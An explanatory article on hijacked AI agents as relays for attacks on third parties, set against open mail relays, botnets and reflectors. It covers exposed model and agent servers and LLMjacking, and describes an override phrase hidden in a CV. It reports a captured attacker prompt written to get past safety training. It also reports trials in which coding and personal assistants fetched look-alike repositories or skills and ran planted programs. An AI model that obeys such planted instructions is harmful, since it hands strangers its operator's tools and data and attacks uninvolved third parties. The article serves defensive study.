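# Hijacked AI agents as relays for attacks on third parties

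## Mail relays, botnets, reflectors and AI agents: the background

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a command line or a payment account, so that it can act as well as answer. The person or organisation that runs the agent, its operator, decides which tools it may use. An agent is hijacked when it carries out an outsider's instructions without the operator's consent. The obvious victim is the operator, whose files and money are within reach. But a hijacked agent can also send mail, post messages and open connections to third parties, who have no link to the operator or to the provider, the company that hosts the model or the agent service. The agent is then a relay, because the attacker's actions reach these third parties under somebody else's name.

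The internet has had relays of this kind since the 1990s. Spammers first sent unsolicited bulk mail through other companies' mail servers and later through infected computers. Other attackers bounced traffic off public services that were working as intended. Each problem needed a different remedy because the machines worked in different ways.

### How a mail server relays a message

Email travels across the internet using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The standard, *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), defines a relay as a server that receives a message from one machine and transmits it to another, changing nothing except to add a line of trace information. In one example from the standard, John Q. Public at bar.com writes to Jones at xyz.com about the next board meeting.

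1. bar.com looks up xyz.com in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. The directory lists two servers that take mail for xyz.com: xyz.com itself as first choice, and foo.com as a backup.
2. bar.com tries to connect to xyz.com and fails, so it connects to foo.com.
3. bar.com transmits the sender's address, the recipient's address and then the text. foo.com confirms receipt, and from that moment it must either deliver the message or report that it could not.
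4. foo.com makes the same lookup, skips the entry that points to itself, and reaches xyz.com.
5. foo.com transmits the message with one new line at the top, which records that it came from bar.com by way of foo.com.

xyz.com therefore receives John's message over a connection from foo.com, and the added line is the only record of the connection from bar.com.

In the example, foo.com forwards mail for xyz.com as its listed backup. An open relay forwards mail for anyone, to any address. This was once the normal setting, for sensible reasons. Forwarding for strangers made mail robust because a server with better routing information could make up for one that was misconfigured, according to *Good Practice In Minimising Email Abuse* (2007), a guide from RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe. Equipment failed often and abuse was rare, according to *The return of the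 open relays* (2013) by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus. *Open Relays and Mail Sinks*, an article from the mail delivery consultancy Word to the Wise, describes sharing one's server with people nearby as "polite and neighborly".

Around 1997 the company Cyber Promotions began sending mass advertising by email, and administrators soon blocked its addresses. By Spamhaus's account, the company then sent its mail through other people's servers, many thousands of messages through each. The traffic often filled the server's connection, so that its owner could neither send nor receive, and the clean-up took hours. Relaying also reduced the sender's work, because a spammer could submit one message with a long list of recipients and leave the relay to copy it, which RIPE NCC described as a kind of amplification. It hid the origin of the mail well enough to mislead less skilled people. Even victims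 who identified the spammer faced legal complications. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) gives the example of a sender in the United States, an innocent relay in Sweden and recipients back in the United States.

Lindberg proposed that a server accept a message only if the recipient belongs to one of its own domains or to a domain it has agreed to forward mail for, or if the server has authorised the connecting machine. John's message still arrives under this rule, because foo.com has agreed to take mail for xyz.com. In May 1998 Sendmail, a mail server program, began refusing unauthorised relaying by default, according to its *8.9.0 Release Notes* (1998). Administrators could restore the old behaviour with a setting named "promiscuous_relay".

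Almost nobody lost anything by the change, because most sites no longer needed to forward mail for strangers. Lindberg warned, however, that sites with gateways to other mail systems might reject correctly addressed messages unless they first made a careful inventory. Ordinary relaying continues, and the 2025 draft revision of the standard, IETF's *SMTP* (2025), still calls it "an important feature". Lindberg did not expect the rule to end spam. Even if 99 per cent of servers adopted it, spammers would find the remaining one per cent or connect directly to each recipient's server, which would use more of their own resources. Spamhaus reported that during 2003 they moved on to other insecure servers and to infected computers.

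### Infected machines and their controller

A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by one attacker. The attacker first breaks into each machine, for example with a virus or through a flaw in its software, and installs a program that waits for orders over a channel known as command and control. The attacker can then have all the machines send spam at once, or flood a given address with traffic until it becomes unreachable. An infected computer usually keeps working, so its owner may notice nothing.

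*An Analysis of Using Reflectors for Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Paxson, 2001) explains why using many machines helps the attacker. Traffic from hundreds or thousands of places is hard to separate from legitimate traffic. The infected machines can also put false source addresses on their traffic, which hides both them and the attacker controlling them. If the victim traces the machines anyway, stopping the flood may mean installing hundreds of filters or contacting hundreds of administrators.

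Changing a setting does not fix an infected machine, because the attacker's own program is running on it. Someone has to remove the program and close the security hole that let it in, or the infection may return. The owner is best placed to do this, but often does not know about the problem and is not its main victim.

### Reflectors

A reflector is a working public service that an attacker can induce to send traffic to a victim. A computer that sends a packet of data to a server writes its own address on the packet, and the server replies to that address. Some protocols do not check that the address belongs to the sender, so an attacker can send a request that carries the victim's address, and the server will reply to the victim.

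The answer is also often larger than the request. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency last revised in 2019, measures this by the amplification factor, which is the bytes of content in the answer divided by the bytes of content in the request. The factor is 28 to 54 for the domain name system, about 557 for the protocol computers use to set their clocks, and 10,000 to 51,000 for Memcached, a program that stores data for quick retrieval.

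Reflection is useful to an attacker even without amplification. Paxson counted as a reflector any machine that returns a packet when it receives one, which takes in all web servers. Suppose an attacker controls *N*<sub>s</sub> infected machines, each sending at rate *F*, and spreads their requests over *N*<sub>r</sub> reflectors. If answers are the same size as requests, each reflector sends at the rate

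*F′* = (*N*<sub>s</sub> / *N*<sub>r</sub>) × *F*.

With a thousand infected machines and a million reflectors, each reflector sends only a thousandth of what each infected machine does. That may be too little traffic to alert the reflector's owner, even though the victim receives all of it combined. The victim can immediately see the reflectors' addresses, but these belong to innocent parties, who see requests that appear to come from the victim.

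CISA advises owners of reflectors to limit the rate of responses and remove services that nobody needs. But a public web server has to answer strangers. A better remedy is for administrators of the networks where the forged packets originate to block packets whose source addresses do not belong there. Paxson agreed that universal blocking of this kind would greatly reduce the threat, but he did not count on it. He also rejected building a tracing mechanism into the reflectors' own software, because it would require upgrades to a very large number of systems, many of whose owners had no direct incentive to make them.

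### One kind of harm, three remedies

In each of these cases a machine does work for a stranger, the victim sees the machine but not the attacker, and the harm falls on people who gained nothing. Lindberg called unauthorised relaying a theft of the owner's resources that also puts the owner's reputation at risk. He added that recipients can no longer block the spam without also blocking legitimate mail from the same server. The victim of a reflection attack has the same problem when it needs the reflector for its own business.

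The remedies have much less in common.

| | Open relay | Infected machine | Reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the machine | Sound, with a permissive setting | Runs the attacker's program | Sound and correctly set up |
| What the attacker needs | A connection | A break-in | A false return address |
| Remedy | Refuse to forward between strangers | Remove the program and repair the flaw | Limit answers, and block forged packets where they start |
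| Who must act | The server's administrator | The owner, who may not know | Mostly networks that are neither reflector nor victim |
| What the remedy costs the machine's owner | Almost nothing | Time and sometimes money | Little for limits, the whole service for closure |

A change of default can spread a fix that takes little effort and that one person can make, as it did with Sendmail. When the fix depends on an owner who is unaware of the problem or on a distant network, there has to be a way to find that party and give them a reason to act.

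### Agents, their tools and their permissions

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program assembles a text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results so far, and the model continues that text. If the continuation contains a tool request in an agreed format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done. The model can reach a mailbox only through the program, which uses the passwords and permissions that the operator has given it.

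Some agents run on a provider's servers, where the provider can observe what they do, stop them, and change a setting for all its customers at once. Other agents run on the operator's own machine, often with access to its files and saved passwords, and connect to the internet from its network address. The model behind such an agent may still run on a provider's servers. That provider sees the text that passes to and from the model, but not necessarily everything the program does as a result. If the operator also runs the model locally, no provider sees anything. Repairs then depend on many separate owners, as they did with mail servers and home computers.

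In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its job, and the agent follows them. The attacker can therefore steer the agent without a password. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

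The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database cannot confuse them. A language model has no such separation, because its input is a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make an attack harder by marking outside material as data or by training the model to give priority to its proper instructions. But David C argued that these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way the database attack is.

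Suppose Jones lets an agent read and answer his mail, and a stranger sends him a message with a hidden instruction to send a certain text to five hundred addresses. If the agent obeys, xyz.com's mail server receives five hundred messages from an authorised user, and Lindberg's rule correctly lets them pass. The stranger has then used the agent to send mail through a server that is closed to strangers.

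Mail administrators have faced a similar problem before. Most of the new open relays that Spamhaus found in 2012 and 2013 involved a firewall or security appliance in front of a mail server that was usually well configured. The device forwarded a stranger's message to the server from a trusted internal address, so the server treated the message as a local user's and sent it out.

### The confused deputy

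In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a stranger can induce to misuse its own authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

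The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler received its extra permission. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. To get debugging output, a user passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot direct the output there.

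The compiler received the user's file name in a known place, so a programmer could tell whose request it was, but an agent receives its task and the stranger's message as one text. This is why David C called language models "inherently confusable" and advised designers to limit what a confused model can do. Capabilities can help with that, because an agent that holds only the means to reply to one correspondent cannot write to five hundred. David C also passed on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once Jones's agent had read a stranger's mail, it could do no more than the stranger could.

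That rule is the nearest equivalent to closing a relay, but it sacrifices more usefulness. Mail servers no longer needed to forward mail for strangers, whereas people want agents largely because they can read what strangers have written and act on it. In this respect an agent looks more like a reflector, which isn't faulty and is useful only while it stays open. An agent that takes commands from anyone who connects to it is closer to an open relay, and its operator may be able to close it with a setting. An agent that has installed a malicious skill, an add-on package of instructions and code, resembles an infected machine and needs cleaning. The older case that an agent most resembles therefore seems to depend on how the attacker got in.

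## Agents and model servers that strangers can use directly

Spammers could use an open mail relay just by connecting to it, and some AI software is now open in a similar way. A model server is a program that runs a language model and returns text to whoever sends it a request. An agent's control panel is a web page where the operator gives the agent orders and changes its settings. People usually install these for their own use, but either can end up accepting requests from anyone on the internet.

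A stranger who connects to a model server can only get text from it, but one who takes over an agent can also use its tools.

### Exposed Ollama servers

Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. By default, it listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. An owner who wants to use the model from another device can change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections from every network the machine is on. Strangers can then connect without a password unless a router or firewall blocks them.

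SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* is the main evidence on how often this happens. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable services, and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

The larger figure is a total for the whole period, and far fewer hosts were available on any one day. Of all the hosts counted, 36 per cent appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. If the scanner identified hosts by network address, as scanners usually do, it also counted a home computer again each time its address changed. An attacker who wants a dependable service would probably find even fewer hosts suitable. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 highly capable hosts with an average uptime of 87 per cent.

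A stranger who uses one of these hosts gets free computation, since the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The stranger also escapes supervision. Commercial providers limit how fast customers can send requests, look for abuse and close accounts, whereas an exposed Ollama server has no accounts. SentinelLABS expected spammers, phishers and disinformation campaigns to benefit most, because they need large volumes of text. The most common model size on these hosts was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small, and most models were in a compressed format that lets them run on ordinary hardware. Such models are probably better suited to bulk writing than to difficult break-ins.

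Over 48 per cent of the hosts in the study advertised "tool-calling" in the description they return to anyone who asks. The label means only that the installed model can write tool requests. SentinelLABS took it to mean that the hosts can execute functions, and rated tool use on an exposed host without proper authentication as the most severe risk in the study. With Ollama, however, the program that runs the tools belongs to the caller, who sends the tool descriptions along with the question. A stranger who brings tools to such a server can therefore use the model for free to plan, but has to carry out the plan from another machine. The owner's files and accounts can be reached only if the owner has also connected an agent program to the model and left that open. The scan did not count how many owners had done so.

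Many of the hosts in the study are on home broadband networks, whose addresses websites tend to trust because they usually belong to people. SentinelLABS also warned that attackers could pass malicious traffic through these hosts to get around defences based on an address's reputation. Relaying traffic this way requires software on the host that opens connections on request. A server that only returns text hides the attacker from the companies that sell access to models, but not from the victim, because it never sends the victim anything.

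Tool servers are closer to the old open mail relays. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools, and an MCP server offers tools to any program that speaks the protocol. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (Censys, 2026) reports that the protocol does not enforce authentication and that many deployments run without it. Censys found 12,520 reachable services at 8,758 addresses within four days of starting its search. A stranger can call the tools on an open MCP server without using the owner's model. The danger to third parties depends on the tool. A weather lookup is harmless, but a tool that sends mail for anybody works almost exactly as an open mail relay did.

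### Counting OpenClaw's control panels

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as email, calendars and smart-home devices. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It became popular that week, and companies that scan the internet began to report large numbers of exposed control panels.

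Censys published an early count of exposed OpenClaw instances in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, published its own count in February. Infosecurity Magazine reported it in *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, as did Constantinescu (2026) later in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. In October, Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, and Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reported further Censys figures.

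| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Exposed OpenClaw panels or instances | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys | 2 | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | more than 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Pogorelec |
| July | Censys | more than 54,000 | Sabin |

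Part of the difference is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so counts taken a few days apart could differ severalfold.

The methods also differed. Censys searched for web pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in the title, so it would have missed any panel that already used the newest name. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 network addresses, so counting addresses instead would have given a figure about 29% lower.

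A new scanner also takes time to find what is already there. SecurityScorecard found its first 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Jeremy Turner, its head of threat intelligence, attributed the later rise to adoption, which was certainly fast but is unlikely to have tripled the number within days on its own. Censys's count of MCP services rose from 12,520 to over 21,000 in the eight days after its first report. Censys had warned that the number would change quickly because adoption was growing and its scanners were still finding more services.

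The most important question is whether a visitor who reaches a panel can do anything with it. Censys found 21,639 panels but noted that most still asked for a token, a long secret that works like a password, so most of what it counted were login pages.

A token does not help if the software behind it has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the machine. SecurityScorecard considered 12,812 of the instances open to such attacks and warned that an attacker would inherit whatever access the agent had. Its estimates of the vulnerable share ranged from 63 per cent in the first reports to 35.4 per cent in its own article. It also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, which Infosecurity Magazine took as a sign that attackers were already getting in. This is weak evidence, because a link between an address and an earlier breach does not show that the attacker came in through the agent, or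 even that the agent was there at the time.

The fall from April to July is hard to interpret. Operators may have closed their panels, hidden them or lost interest in OpenClaw, or Censys may have changed how it recognises a panel. Its wider count of exposed AI software did change between the preview and final editions of its 2026 report. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) gave over 294,000 addresses running any of 43 products, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The final report, as Pogorelec described it, gave 267,915 addresses and 44 products, up from 164,088. Both editions show growth of a little over 60 per cent in nine months, so the growth rate is more reliable than the totals.

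n8n, a program for automating work that can connect agents to other services, accounts for 113,926 hosts in that final count, more than OpenClaw. These servers store the passwords and keys for the services they connect to. Of the servers that reveal their version, 76.1 per cent run one with at least one critical flaw. Sabin cautioned that the findings do not establish whether the systems can be exploited.

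The newest count covers agents built for attacking. In November 2026 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, described daily scans for 15 programs of this type in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Each program lets an agent look for vulnerable systems and break into them with little human help. The scans found about 4,200 exposed instances, according to Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026). Both security testers and criminals use such programs, so the figure doesn't measure the number of attackers. But an outsider who took over one of these agents would find the attack tools already installed.

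### OpenClaw's default settings

People disagreed about why so many OpenClaw panels were reachable. Constantinescu described agents deployed with "convenience-first defaults", and some accounts said that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network by default. But Censys wrote in January that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, and that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access.

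Censys was right about ordinary machines, where OpenClaw's current documentation gives the loopback address as the default. But many people run server software in containers, which are isolated environments often created with a program called Docker. Inside a container, the loopback address refers to the container itself, so with Docker's usual networking, the operator's browser cannot open the panel, even on the same computer.

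The project first addressed this in its documentation. In the commit *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, it advised Docker users either to share the host's network or to make OpenClaw listen on all interfaces. The documentation now gives conflicting defaults for containers. The configuration reference lists loopback as the default there too. According to another page, OpenClaw defaults to loopback on regular hosts but listens on all interfaces when it detects that it is running in a container. Most likely, the default changed and one page is out of date. Even if OpenClaw listens on all interfaces, the panel is reachable from outside only if the operator has also opened a route into the container.

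Authentication is on by default in all of these cases. The setup wizard generates a token, and OpenClaw will not start on a non-loopback address unless the operator has configured authentication. OpenClaw also has a mode without authentication, but the wizard does not offer it, and the documentation reserves it for trusted local use.

Most of the tens of thousands of exposed panels are therefore reachable because somebody changed a setting or ran the software in a container, not because of the plain default. The same is true of Ollama, which also starts out closed. An agent's operator often has a reason to undo the safe default, such as wanting to give the agent orders from a phone, whereas few mail administrators had a reason to undo Sendmail's. How open the machine is after the change depends on whether a second barrier remains. OpenClaw requires a token and Ollama has nothing comparable,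 so an exposed Ollama server is the more open of the two, even though it can do less.

### Evidence that strangers use exposed models

Security researchers study attackers with honeypots, decoy machines that imitate a vulnerable service and record what visitors send. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that posed as an AI server. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed the server within three hours. An hour later, visitors began testing what it could do. Over the following month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23 per cent of which aimed to find AI capabilities or exploit models and agents. The rest was other traffic, so the total is a poor measure of interest in AI.

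Stealing access to someone else's model is called LLMjacking. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reported 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on decoys that imitated exposed AI systems, and traced part of the activity to a commercial marketplace for stolen access. The attackers looked up targets in Shodan and Censys, services that are also used to measure exposure, and began their attempts within hours of a server appearing in the results, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

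Other thieves steal the keys to commercial accounts instead of using exposed servers. This gives them stronger models, and the victim gets the bill. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts and its incident-response company Mandiant found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Victims can at least see from a bill of that size that something is wrong, while the owner of an exposed Ollama server may notice only that the computer is slow.

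There is less evidence of scanning for OpenClaw itself. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) recorded 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April for files belonging to OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools, including files that hold passwords and keys. All the requests came from one address, and he found no other source for them in the database that collects reports from sensors like his. His sensor did not imitate an OpenClaw panel, so it could not have shown what visitors do once they find one.

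Some strangers connect their own agents to exposed model servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes 18 requests to a decoy server, all from one source, that appeared to come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sender can easily fake the labels on a request, so the researchers ran Codex against their own servers and found that its requests had the same structure. Someone had connected a working agent to the decoy and was trying to use the decoy as its model, an arrangement that Ollama's tool label makes possible.

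### The agent that Symantec captured

On 21 October 2026, the security company Symantec published the most detailed case so far. Its decoy posed as an unprotected AI service. During the summer, attackers sent the decoy their complete working instructions, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) gives the contents of those instructions.

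The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break into them through flaws in common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. It was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The request included about 74 tool definitions, including tools for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet. Another part of the text was meant to overcome the safety training of commercial models. It described reading passwords and configuration files as routine development work, and cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

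*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the model chooses each step, while the tool's own modules do the scanning, break-ins and mining against separate victims. The owner of the exposed model pays for the planning. The third parties under attack see traffic from wherever the modules run, and tracing it would not lead them to the model. By contrast, an open mail relay's address appeared on every message it passed on.

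Symantec found that the attackers also sought out gateways, servers through which a company's staff share its paid accounts with model providers. When attackers use an open gateway, the provider receives their malicious instructions and can refuse them or close the account. But the account belongs to the company that left the gateway open, so closing it also stops that company's legitimate work, just as blocking a mail relay stopped its ordinary mail.

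A day after the first request, another arrived from a different address. It asked the model to decode a string of characters, described only as a command to run. The string contained a script that would download mining software, apparently meant for servers that manage cameras. A model that can only write would have just returned the decoded text, but an agent with a command line might have run the script and infected the machine.

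Symantec's decoy ran neither the tools nor the script. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the attackers intended and how they organised it, but it doesn't show how many systems they broke into or whether a typical exposed model could have done the job. Symantec said that none of the techniques was new. Its researchers were concerned about the combination, because an attacker with little skill can give the model a goal and leave it to work.

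The case also shows that attackers risk exposing their operation when they use a stranger's model. They have to send it the plan, the tool list and the results of each step, and they cannot easily tell a decoy from a careless owner's server. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find out which models it offered, to use stolen keys or to find exposed configuration files.

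### What a scan misses

A scanner identifies a service by connecting to it and recognising the response, so it also counts decoys that imitate the response well. Censys had this problem in another part of its 2026 survey, and in August it removed some industrial control systems because they were probably not real. Decoys for AI services are now common enough that they may inflate counts of those services too, although nobody has published an estimate.

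Internet scans miss some machines entirely. Many OpenClaw operators reportedly reach their agents through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that carries the connection without opening the machine itself to the internet, and Censys found no reliable figure for how many do. An ordinary scan cannot show whether these agents are well protected.

An IP address does not always identify a server's owner. In the Ollama study, SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method. Even when the network is known, it may belong to a broadband company with thousands of customers, only one of whom can change the server's settings.

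The largest omission is agents that accept no outside connections but read their operator's mail and browse the web. A stranger can leave instructions for them in an email or on a web page.

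## Instructions planted where agents will read them

An attacker who plants text where an agent will read it can hijack the agent even if its settings are all correct. The number of agents that one planted text hijacks depends on how many read it and how many of those follow its instructions.

### Content sent to a target and content left for anyone

The CV with hidden text and the stranger's message to Jones each went to a chosen target. The agent will probably read text sent this way, since mail and calendar invitations arrive without any action by the user. But the attacker needs an address for every victim and has to send something to each one, and many agents have no inbox. A coding assistant, for example, may take in outside text only when it downloads something.

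An attacker can also leave instructions on a public web page or in a software package and wait for agents to fetch them. One copy can reach any number of victims, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they are. This suits a botnet operator, who wants many machines and rarely cares who owns them.

Attackers who plant instructions on a page have difficulty getting agents to read it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, describe a trade-off. Anyone can publish on an obscure page, but few agents will fetch it, while a page that many agents fetch usually has an owner who protects it. Their attack avoids this trade-off because agents often request popular resources by the wrong name, and an attacker may be able to register that name.

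### Wrong names for popular projects

GitHub is a website where programmers share code in repositories. A repository's address contains the owner's name and the project's name, but people tend to remember only the project's. When a user tells a coding agent to download a project by that name alone, the language model has to supply the owner. If the project is newer than the model's training data, the model usually gives a plausible but wrong owner.

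Spira and colleagues measured this with six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked each model 100 times for the command to download each of 15 projects. The models gave a wrong owner in 0.9 per cent of answers about five projects from 2013 to 2018 and in 92.4 per cent of answers about ten popular projects from 2025. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a 2025 project, the model never gave the right owner.

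A wrong name is useful to an attacker only if it is available to register and comes up often. Of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, 27 per cent contained an owner's name that anyone could have registered. Many other wrong answers named real GitHub users or placeholders that nobody could register. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the answers. At least two of the available names came from all six models, so a few registrations could catch users of several companies' products. Criminals have long registered misspellings of popular web addresses to catch people who mistype them, but here the model makes the mistake and repeats it for many users.

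An agent can avoid the mistake by looking up the name. The researchers ran Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, 1,500 times on five recent projects with three models and got 1,381 usable addresses.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 | 62 | 93.4% |
| Agent did not search | 4 | 438 | 0.9% |

When the agent did not search, 99.1 per cent of the addresses were wrong. The agent chose when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the gap is very large, and the obvious cause is that a model cannot recall a name missing from its training data.

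Whether the agent searches depends on details a user would hardly think about. When the user ordered a download, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21 per cent. When the user asked the agent to print the download command instead, Gemini searched in 2 per cent and Claude in 49 per cent. Searching does not always lead to the right address. For one project that shared its name with others, even the safest phrasing led to a wrong address about half the time.

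Spira and colleagues recommend that developers make their agents search before every download. A few companies make the most popular coding agents, so this fix could spread through updates, much as Sendmail's new default did. GitHub and similar sites could also reserve the wrong names that agents are most likely to use.

The companies' replies suggest that this may take some time. GitHub said that it expects people to create repositories under available names and that it saw no security risk in its own service. Cursor's reward programme excludes prompt injection. Anthropic and xAI said the problem fell outside their programmes for security flaws and referred the researchers to separate addresses for problems with model behaviour. Google filed a bug with the product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. Each reply is defensible on its own, because the attack relies on a model's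 error, an agent's failure to check and a website's open registration, and no single company controls all three.

### Trials with real assistants

To test the complete attack, the researchers registered the most likely wrong address of one popular project and put a harmless copy of the project there. In 20 trials with each coding assistant, they counted how often it downloaded the copy. They then added malicious instructions to the files on their own machine and counted how often the assistant carried them out. They tested personal assistants such as OpenClaw the same way using a skill, with 10 trials for each combination of assistant and model.

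Some of the instructions told the assistant to run a program from the attacker, which is what a botnet needs. Others told it to misuse its own tools, for instance by sending the user's conversation to an outside address. Taking both together, the attack succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of trials with coding assistants and 40 to 100 per cent with personal assistants. These are the results for running a program:

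| Assistant | Model | Fetched the planted copy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
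| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The contents of the planted files did not lead any of the coding assistants to refuse. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the files only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the project, while Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes opened them unprompted. Among the personal assistants, only OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it still ran the attacker's program in four of ten trials.

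NanoClaw's developers replied that the program had stayed inside their assistant's container, as they intended. The container protects the operator's files, but it protects third parties less, because a program in a container with internet access can still send traffic to them.

### How many machines one false name might catch

Suppose 10,000 people ask Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to download a popular project by its name alone. At the rates in the table, 7 in 20 requests would fetch the attacker's copy, and 5 in 7 of those would run the attacker's program:

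10,000 × 7/20 × 5/7 = 2,500.

One registration would yield 2,500 compromises. But the sevens in the calculation cancel, so the estimate rests on 5 successes in 20 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 11 to 47 per cent, so the number of compromises could be anywhere from 1,100 to 4,700. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 per cent.

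The interval accounts only for sampling error in the 20 trials, which all used one project and one version of Cursor. A version that searched first might almost never fetch the copy. Many people paste a full address instead of typing a name. Some of the 10,000 requests would come from the same machines, and GitHub might delete the false repository before most of them arrived. The estimate is best read as showing that one planted copy could compromise thousands of machines if the conditions held.

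Spira and colleagues showed that each step of the attack works on products that people use, without a stolen password or a flaw in the victim's software. Once the attacker's program is running, it no longer depends on the agent, so the computer needs the same cleaning as any other infected machine. The researchers did not build a botnet, and no trial ran from a public download to a compromise without their stepping in to change the files. They also never published a malicious file, so they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, would have caught one.

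### Malicious skills

A skill suits an attacker even better than a repository, because it contains instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. ClawHub offered more than 56,000 skills when researchers studied it. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for software, and the assistant has to work out the identifier from the display name. OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 requests for 14 skills.

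The researchers picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause trouble, so the 91 per cent is not an average for the marketplace. More worryingly, when they requested ClawHub's second most downloaded skill 40 times across four models, they never got it, and 38 of the requests led to the same unregistered identifier. ClawHub accepted that such errors are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous names.

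Criminals have distributed malicious skills without this trick. Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 on ClawHub, which would be about 1.5 per cent of the catalogue if the count and the catalogue's total dated from the same day. The count does not show how many people installed the skills. A marketplace can delete a malicious skill, but copies may remain on users' machines.

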